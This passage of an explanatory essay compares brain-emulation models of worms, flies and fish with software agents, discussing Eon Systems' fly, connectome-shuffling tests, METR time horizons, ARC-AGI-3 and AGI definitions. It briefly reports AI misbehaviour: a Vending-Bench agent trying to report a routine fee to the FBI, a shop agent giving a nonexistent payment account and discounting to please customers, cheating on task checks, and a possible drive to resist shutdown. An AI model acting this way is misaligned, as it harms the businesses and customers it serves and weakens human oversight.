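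*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *simulation*, which matches what a system does, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the person's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

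### Worms

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and was the first animal with a complete connectome. OpenWorm, an open project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm. Other researchers still use its model of the nervous system, c302. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), for example, uses it to run a worm model on a brain-inspired chip. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, learning and finding food by smell were still future goals for OpenWorm in 2025.

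Other worm models have gone further with single behaviours. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that combine brains and bodies, describes one in which a simulated worm moves towards an attractive target.

Even a nervous system this small is hard to copy because a connectome records which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strong each synapse is or how each neuron responds. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that signals in living worms do not spread as the anatomy predicts.

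### A fly brain from its wiring

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain into a working model. They used the same simple equation for every neuron:

τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, which drifts back towards its resting value *v*₀ (−52 millivolts) unless input *g* pushes it away. The constant τ, 20 milliseconds, sets how fast the voltage changes. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. Each time it fires, it raises (if excitatory) or lowers (if inhibitory) the input of every neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The input fades within milliseconds, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

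Shiu's team tuned only one number, the strength per synapse. They set it so that sugar would activate the neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model then predicted which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. This is good evidence that the wiring alone contains a lot of information about behaviour, but the model had no body and could not learn.

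### Trained flies, rats and fish

In 2025, Google DeepMind and the Janelia research campus published a simulated fly with an anatomically detailed body. They used reinforcement learning to train its controllers to walk and fly realistically, following high-level steering signals. The simulated fly can also use vision to fly along a corridor. Its controllers are ordinary artificial neural networks, so the result shows what a fly's body can do under good control, but not how a fly's brain controls it.

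Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) came closer to modelling the brain with their virtual rodent, a neural network trained to move a simulated rat body so that it imitated the recorded movements of real rats. They compared the network's activity with recordings from two movement-related areas of the rats' brains, and found that it predicted the recordings better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. This suggests that these areas, like the network, work out the forces needed for a desired movement. But the virtual rodent has no motivation of its own to rear up or run, because it copies movements that a rat has already chosen.

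Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, tried to supply such a reason. Their simulated zebrafish larva has six body segments and five joints, and it gets no external reward. It starts with a fixed world model learned in ordinary water and learns a second one in its current surroundings. It rewards itself when the two models' predictions differ more than they recently have.

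Keller and colleagues tested the simulated fish on a behaviour known from real larvae. If an experimenter holds a larva's head still and moves the scenery past it, the larva swims hard but gets nowhere, and eventually stops trying. The simulated fish also switched between swimming and giving up. Its network accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in recordings of neurons and astrocytes, a type of support cell, from the brains of real fish.

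"Curiosity" here is a formula that Keller and colleagues designed with this behaviour in mind, so the resemblance is partly built in. But the choice of formula mattered, because the other curiosity formulas they tried did not produce such stable switching. The simulated fish has no predators to flee or prey to catch.

### The Eon fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco start-up called Eon Systems claimed much more. Its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. On 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, chief executive Michael Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He acknowledged that the company could not trace the fly's motor neurons, because nobody had scanned its body, and that the fly could not form long-term memories.

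Two days later the company explained how the fly worked. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the software repeats four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae.
2. The brain model, which is the one by Shiu and colleagues, runs for 15 milliseconds.
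3. The software reads a few chosen neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "turn", "walk forward", "groom" or "feed".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The body was NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints. The table shows where the main parts came from.

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Connections between brain neurons | Connectome |
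| Strength of each connection | Synapse count times one constant |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Prediction of its chemical transmitter |
| How strongly a taste or touch drives the brain | Eon's engineers, by hand |
| Which neurons control steering, speed, grooming and feeding | Eon's engineers, based on published experiments |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
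| Activity in the visual system | A separate published model, with little effect on behaviour |

The brain model therefore influenced when the fly walked, turned or groomed, but it did not compute the movements of the six legs. Eon compared this to predicting much of a car's behaviour from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair for studying decisions, but Eon used only a handful of the more than one thousand descending neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to its nerve cord (the insect equivalent of a spinal cord).

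The company described the work much more carefully than Andregg's announcement had, and it listed many limitations. The fly had few senses and few behaviours, and the model largely left out hunger, hormones and learning. Escape worked only in the brain model without the body. The company also wrote that the results did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

### Why the neuron counts differ

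Eon's brain model has about 140,000 neurons, close to the 139,255 in the FlyWire project's finished connectome. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported "over 125,000" for the same model. The lower figure probably comes from an earlier version of the connectome, which Shiu's team used before FlyWire had finished checking it.

Later models have more neurons because they include the nerve cord. Working from the same female fly, Minnick and colleagues simulated 172,433 units, while Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, counted 155,858 neurons. Minnick and colleagues included everything in the list of connections, even 6,404 units that the map labels as something other than neurons, mostly support cells. Muñoz Arias excluded such cells and any that hadn't been at least roughly proofread. He counted 166,700 neurons in a second map, from a male fly.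 None of these counts measures how well a model behaves.

### What neuroscientists objected to

The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) collected several objections. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said that Eon had not explained the 91% figure and should have compared the fly with real data using clear measures. He added that the simulated fly does not fly. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi, who worked on the virtual zebrafish, said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because it lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. The model did include rough estimates of both, but nobody had measured either neuron by neuron.

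The most damaging objection came from Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, who said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to this body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly argues that a body with built-in control of balance, walking and grooming can turn even badly timed signals into something that looks like behaviour. The simple setting makes this worse, because there may be only one sensible action at each moment.

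Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely agreed. He told The Transmitter that the system was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge put the criticisms to him, but conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica. He said uploading was not "a binary concept" and had different levels.

Dividing models into levels is reasonable, since they can capture more or less of a brain. But a company that claims a level has to define it and test for it, and an unexplained figure of 91% is neither a definition nor a test. Eon could have answered Turaga by shuffling the connections in its brain model and showing that the simulated fly then failed, but it published no such test with the announcement.

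Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, The Decoder reported. MIT's McGovern Institute estimates that just mapping that brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues released a simulation that connected a model of the worm's 302-neuron nervous system to a fly's body. The body sent its sensory signals to the worm network, and an artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Brunton's team trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning to imitate real flies. The combined animal, which they called a "digital sphinx", walked like a fly.

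Worms have no legs, so their wiring cannot contain instructions for walking on six. The translator learned the walking, and the worm network only had to supply activity varied enough for the translator to use. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even a network of 300 neurons has enough randomness to move a fly's legs "in a reasonable way".

Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured the right mechanism. Suppose an observer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of working like a real fly brain. A model with the right mechanism would walk convincingly 95% of the time, and a wrong model with a trained translator would do so 90% of the time. Seeing the model walk convincingly should raise the observer's estimate only to about 10.5%. If wrong models walked convincingly just 5% of the time, the same observation should raise it to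 68%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why researchers need to know how often a wrong model would succeed.

The sphinx doesn't prove that Eon's fly was equally meaningless. Eon says its engineers chose the links between brain and body by hand, although The Transmitter reported that the company had used reinforcement learning to join them. Either way, trained controllers produced the walking, so it can't count as evidence for the brain model.

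*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) combines the two routes by using the fly connectome as the structure of a trained controller. The controller's success shows that a network with this structure can learn to control the body, but a network with another structure might learn it too.

### Scrambling the wires

On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the complete map of the male fly's central nervous system, made with Janelia and other partners. Within days people were posting videos of fly brains playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the available source code and concluded that most of the demos had no full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber player had learned a single track and made little use of visual input.

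Researchers have since run the test that Eon's fly lacked, comparing the real wiring with scrambled versions to see what is lost. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, did this for the leg circuits of two male flies. Rhythm did not require the exact wiring, since 9 of 30 scrambled networks for one fly and 14 of 30 for the other were at least as rhythmic as the real one.

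But the real wiring was better than the scrambled wiring at making opposing muscles alternate, as they must when a leg swings back and forth. On a score that rises with this alternation, the two real networks reached 0.31 and 0.17, while the best scrambled ones reached 0.14 and 0.08. This difference would not have been visible in a video of rhythmically twitching legs. Guan and colleagues traced it to neurons that excite one muscle's motor neurons while suppressing those of its opponent.

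Minnick and colleagues tested a whole behaviour in October. They put the female fly's brain and nerve cord into the NeuroMechFly body without training anything, and let the fly search for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. It reached 95% of them. When they shuffled which neurons were connected but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached only 18%. They concluded that the navigation came from the real wiring.

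The following month, Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and found a different explanation. A hand-written rule steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The brain model supplied one number to this rule, setting how attractive the odour was. The table shows the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Brain model | Minnick and colleagues | Rebuilt version | Rebuilt, with the number fixed |
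|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Odour-learning centre removed | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

When Muñoz Arias fixed the number at a value meaning "attractive", the shuffled and damaged brains navigated as well as the real one. When he switched off the steering rule, the fly with the real wiring reached 1.9 sources, the same as a fly wandering at random. His version never matched the original score, so it may differ in other ways. But Minnick and colleagues also found that fixing the number restored the damaged fly's performance, and they acknowledged that their results did not show that the connectome computes the turns.

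The real wiring mattered in this experiment, because the model classified the odour as attractive with that wiring but not with most shuffled versions. Classifying an odour is a much smaller achievement than finding a way around walls to food. Even a comparison with shuffled wiring can mislead if engineers have built most of the skill into other parts of the system.

### What the whole nervous system does in a body

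Muñoz Arias also tested what the two complete maps do by themselves. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend the proboscis. They still did this when he shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, but not when he shuffled them more widely, so the response depends on which types of neuron connect rather than on the exact partners. Both flies also resisted when something pushed a leg joint. This resistance remained in 39 of 40 tests in which he replaced the muscles with various motors and artificial muscles, which suggests that it comes from the wiring.

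Neither nervous system could keep the body upright. With all six legs on the ground the fly tipped over, and in free flight it tilted past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. Trained or engineered controllers fixed both problems, and the connectome could then steer those controllers. The missing coordination may depend on things the maps leave out, such as the true strength of synapses or direct electrical links between neurons, or the simulated bodies may be at fault.

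A few of the missing behaviours appear in other models, but usually with help:

| Behaviour of a living fly | What the simulations have shown |
|---|---|
| Feeding | The fly extends its proboscis to sugar on the mouthparts, but not to sugar under its feet, as living flies do. |
| Walking and flight | Trained controllers manage both. The wiring alone manages neither. |
| Escape | An approaching disc triggers a take-off signal in the male model, but the simulated fly cannot take off. |
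| Grooming | Eon's brain model triggers it, and a ready-made controller moves the legs. |
| Navigation | The fly reaches odours with a hand-written steering rule. |
| Learning | The fly learns to avoid an odour when the experimenters supply the punishment signal. |
| Courtship | One simulated fly chases a target, which is at most a small part of courtship. |
| Sleep | None of these models sleeps. |

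Minnick and colleagues added learning by weakening certain synapses in the simulated brain's odour-learning centre whenever a punishment signal arrived. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. At first, however, punishment without any odour had nearly the same effect, so the flies had not really learned about the odour. Many of the neurons that should respond to odours were active all the time. After Minnick and colleagues cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15%, the flies avoided the odour only if it had come with punishment. Eon's fly lacked this kind of lasting learning, but Minnick's flies still relied on the hand-written rule to turn away.

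The successes in the table belong to different models, and not every row has one. Muñoz Arias came closest to testing everything together when he switched on all the senses at once. The foraging fly did not steer towards the odour, and the signal from the sugar under its feet never reached the neuron that controls feeding. In the male model, a rotating drum around the fly set off the take-off signal in 18 of 20 runs, although nothing was approaching.

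None of these simulated flies gets hungry, so none has to decide whether food is worth a risk. The simulations are also very short. Each run of the rebuilt odour experiment lasted 20 seconds, while a real fruit fly has to feed itself, avoid danger and find a mate over several weeks.

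## Are today's software agents integrated general agents?

The simulated flies have realistic bodies but few abilities. Software agents usually have no body, but a single agent can repair a program, draw up a floor plan and learn an unfamiliar game. They have the best claim of any current AI systems to be general. They are less clearly integrated, because much of their memory is stored in files outside the model and people still choose most of their goals.

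### How an agent does a job

Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a shop's website charges some customers twice. The agent is a language model in a scaffold, and it works in a loop:

1. The scaffold puts together the model's input. This includes the request, a description of each tool, and any memory files that look relevant, such as last week's note on how the shop stores its orders.
2. The model works through the problem in text, often at length, and then writes a command, such as a search for the payment code.
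3. The scaffold checks that the agent has permission, runs the command and adds the result to the input.
4. The model reads the longer input and chooses its next step, which might be opening a file, changing a line or running a test.
5. When the input gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Developers call this compaction.
6. When the model judges that the job is finished, it writes a report and saves anything useful to a memory file.

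The model's weights usually don't change during a job, so if someone deletes the memory file, the agent starts the next job without anything it learned in this one.

For a bigger job, one copy of the model can act as a manager that divides up the work, starts other copies with their own instructions, and combines their reports. One copy could read the payment code while another reads the complaints. The copies have identical weights, but each can see what another found only through a message or a shared file. If the copy reading complaints doesn't report that every affected customer had clicked the button twice, the copy reading code may search the wrong file for an hour. The team is organised more like an office than a brain, and it helps most when the parts of the job don't depend much on each other.

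### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person takes to complete tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this works. METR pays professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

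P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and P(*t*) is the agent's chance of success. The horizon *h* is the task length at which that chance is one half, and *k* sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. An attempt generally counts as a success if its result passes an automatic check, such as whether a program gives the right output. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by cheating.

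The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so the figure does not show that an agent can run unattended for 27 hours. It also does not show that the agent is reliable. If *k* were 1, an agent with this horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours and 90% of the time on three-hour tasks. Its chance of completing eight three-hour tasks in a row would be only 43%. A mouse that crosses an open floor every night needs far better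 odds, though a software agent, unlike a mouse caught by a cat, can often try again after a failure.

The exact number of hours is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which if anything makes the later gains more impressive.

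Time horizons are useful evidence about integration because METR counts only tasks that do not split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, count as one-hour tasks rather than as one long task. A typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault, so the agent has to use its early findings many steps later. But the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions.

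Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model in training for writing a program that runs, but rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder.

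### Paid work

Freelance projects cover a wider range of abilities. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents real projects that clients had paid people to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, there are 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each.

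The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The project counts as a success if they judge the agent's work to be at least as good, and incomplete work, such as half an animation, earns no credit.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The agents in the mid-2026 tests also had better scaffolds than earlier ones, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. But a system with only a narrow skill could not complete 41% of such a mixed set of projects. This is probably the best evidence that software agents are general.

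Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the freelance projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. An employee also has to notice what needs doing, remember what a client disliked last month and drop one job when a more urgent one arrives.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the tasks differ, but METR has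 also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Games without instructions

A language model may do well at office work because it has read so much about it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, reduces this advantage. The games have no instructions and don't state their rules or goal (ARC Prize, 2026). The player sees a grid of coloured squares, tries some actions, and has to work out what they do and what counts as winning. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

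A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 requires finishing every level with no more actions than a typical person needs. At launch, leading AI systems scored 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure in which a model correctly worked out what one action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By July the best score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next jump was enormous. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran it in two scaffolds (which it calls harnesses). In the standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The provider's scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for newer models:

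| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% without help from the company's own scaffold, so most of the progress came from the model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the scaffold, but that is true only of the last 37 points.

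A good scaffold can still improve a weaker model's performance a lot. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This method reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, and the stronger Fable 5 for games that went badly.

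GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being required to. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it built its own tools. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting, predicting patrols and checking its predictions against what it saw. This looks like a counterexample to Khurram Javed's narrower version of Sutton's claim, which was that no AI had planned using abstractions it had discovered itself.

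Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and in the provider's scaffold Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The DQN program in the mouse labyrinth needed 100,000 steps to learn a single route. Not all AI systems learn slowly, then, although Astra had already had a huge amount of training before it played each game.

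The games are still much simpler than a real environment such as a pantry with a cat in it. Nothing in them changes until the player moves, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Longer and faster games test other abilities. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the role-playing game *Pokémon Blue* in about 800 hours on its first run, compared with a few dozen hours for a person. Its scaffold read information directly from the game's memory, and the model's training data included a lot of writing about Pokémon, so the run tested persistence more than the ability to learn something unfamiliar.

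SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, plays 3D games from the picture on the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate. It could also get better at a new game by practising tasks that a Gemini model set and scored, but the improvement came from further training on the recorded attempts. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 struggled with long tasks and had a short memory of what it had just done, and a wild mouse with either weakness would struggle to survive.

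### Running a shop

Running a business is a better test of whether an agent can keep going, because it has no fixed end. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

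Some runs failed badly, which the average does not show. In one, the model decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Such failures did not coincide with the model's input filling up, so a shortage of memory does not explain them well. Later models were steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a harder version of the test, which lasts a simulated year, with about $8,000.

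In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also set up a real shop in Anthropic's office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in spring 2025 and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one. By December, with newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager, the shop had few loss-making weeks, but people could still talk the agents into bad deals.

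The discounts came from a conflict between pleasing customers and protecting the shop's money, and the model's training had made it too eager to please. A well-fed mouse that kept running out in front of the predator would have a similar problem. Hunger adjusts the mouse's balance between food and safety, but Anthropic's staff had to adjust the shop's balance themselves by changing the instructions, the tools and the model.

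### What notes can and cannot replace

Most of these agents learn during use only by writing notes, which work well for facts, plans and simple rules. After one bad delivery, an agent can write "never order from this supplier again", and it will avoid the supplier as long as the scaffold keeps showing it the note. In this respect it matches the mouse that avoids a flavour after one illness. A thousand other copies of the agent can also read the same note, which is an advantage over the mouse.

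Notes work much less well for anything that is hard to put into words. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle just by reading about balance, and a model that is poor at judging distances in pictures will probably stay poor at it however many notes it keeps. A note also has to reach the model at the right moment. If the agent files its warning under "deliveries" and the scaffold searches for "suppliers", the model won't see the warning when it needs it.

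On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower with a scaffold that made it rely on its own notes than with one that also kept its hidden reasoning. The gap is a rough measure of what notes can leave out. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that models can get better at taking notes. But both scaffolds keep a record of only the current game, and neither makes the model better at the next one.

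To change that, developers would have to let experience alter the weights without ruining what the model already does well. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried this with a network that has a large bank of memory slots. For each batch of new facts, their method changes only the slots that the network uses much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Learning the facts lowered the model's score on older questions by 11%, compared with 89% when the researchers adjusted all the weights. The idea resembles Sutton and Javed's plan to give every weight its own learning rate.

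A team at MIT took a different approach the same year with a method called SEAL. The model reads a new text, writes its own training examples from it, and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing examples that lead to better answers later. The method improved the model's recall of new texts, but after a series of updates the model began to forget earlier texts.

Both experiments used fairly small models and mostly taught them facts. An animal also learns and remembers skills, places and dangers, and it keeps learning for years. If a model's weights kept changing, a company that had tested it for safety would have to keep testing it.

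### The agents against the checklist

| Question | Software agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One system? | Mostly. One model does nearly all the work, but the scaffold controls what reaches it. |
| Many kinds of task? | Yes, as long as the work happens on a computer. |
| Shared memory? | In part. One job can draw on another's notes if the scaffold finds them. |
| Lasting learning? | In part. Files last, but the weights usually stay fixed. |
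| Competing goals? | Only weakly. An agent can weigh speed against quality, but people set the goals. |
| No human rescue? | For hours or days on clear tasks. Evidence for longer periods is thin and mixed. |

Software agents carry out a far wider variety of activities than any other AI system in this comparison. The flies and the maze-runners had a few each.

The last question is hard to answer because people do a lot of work before and after each run. METR's staff choose a scaffold for each model and fix unnecessary failures on a small set of practice tasks before the real test starts. They also often restart runs because the software running the tasks breaks. This help is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best, but a wild mouse has to manage without it.

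### Can ten scores add up to a general mind?

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make general intelligence measurable. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, tested each separately and scored it out of ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
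|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, and models from late 2026 would probably do much better on reasoning and vision. The score for storing memories is the most revealing, because it stayed at zero while the total doubled. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would still have a kind of amnesia.

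*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to fix this by penalising uneven scores. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = [(*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*)

Each *x* is the score for one ability, as a fraction of full marks. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as *p* gets smaller, weak abilities pull the result down more. A system with full marks on five abilities and zero on the other five has an ordinary average of 50%, but gets only 25% when *p* is one half. A system with half marks on everything gets 50% in both cases. The final score combines the results over a range of values of *p*. *Coherence-based measure of AGI*, a post on the same proposal, reports a final score of about 24% for GPT-5 and an ordinary average of 58%.

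This is an improvement, but balance is different from integration. Ten separate programs, each perfect at one ability but unable to exchange information, would together score 100% on both measures. They could see a cat and remember that cats are dangerous, yet never run away. The disruption test suggested for the bee drone would reveal this lack of integration, because the programs have no links to disrupt.

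The two measures also cannot be used to compare an AI with an animal. A mouse would score close to zero on mathematics, reading and general knowledge, and neither measure gives points for finding food or staying alive.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They hold that we attribute general intelligence to other people because of the range and quality of what they do, without inspecting their brains, and that language models now meet the same standard. They think it would be unfair to require a machine to be good at everything or free of mistakes, since no person is. They also argue that general intelligence does not require a body or goals of one's own. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthetic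 voice, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

Hawking is a weaker example than he seems because he spent two decades moving around and handling objects before his illness, and he had a living body all his life. His case shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not whether it could develop without any movement.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that approximating the statistics of human language is not general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 has since weakened that objection somewhat. Its games were new and contained no language, so Astra could not have won them by repeating what people had written about them.

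In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted Astra's launch in September with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard instead called Astra "proto-AGI", because there was no evidence yet of robust ability across the full range of real life.

Much of this dispute comes from people using the same word to mean different things. Chen and colleagues require only breadth and competence, and by that standard they have a good case, which has become stronger since they wrote. Hendrycks and colleagues require lasting memory, so a model that stores nothing new falls short. ARC Prize requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person does. In AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, members of the Hendrycks team say that their definition may differ from other people's but gives the debate a common starting point.

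None of these definitions requires a single system to balance its own needs over a long period, using everything it has learned. Someone can therefore accept that AI has general intelligence and still deny that it matches a whole animal.

### Does a general agent need to get hungry?

By design, software agents lack several things that every animal has. They do not get hungry, tired or ill, and they have no young to feed. They also have no single life to lose, because people can pause them, copy them or restore them from a backup.

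An agent can be general without needs such as hunger, at least if "general" means able to solve many kinds of problem, such as proving theorems. But an animal's needs determine what it does next when nobody has given it an order, and they keep changing its priorities as conditions change. Software relies on instructions for this. An agent that has to manage on its own for months would need something that serves the same function as an animal's needs.

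A limited budget already works a little like hunger, since the agent in Vending-Bench goes out of business if it runs out of money. Developers have a good reason not to copy animals too closely here, because an agent with a strong drive to stay alive might resist being switched off.

An experimenter could adapt the experiment on hungry and well-fed mice to a software agent by varying its budget. The agent would run the same simulated shop with $50 in some runs and $5,000 in others, and each time it would be offered a cheap supplier that sometimes fails to deliver. Without being told to, a careful agent should refuse the supplier when a failed delivery could ruin it and accept when it has enough cash to absorb the loss. The experimenter could then change the agent's cash halfway through a run and see how soon its choices changed.

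## Can robots yet do what an animal's body and brain do together?

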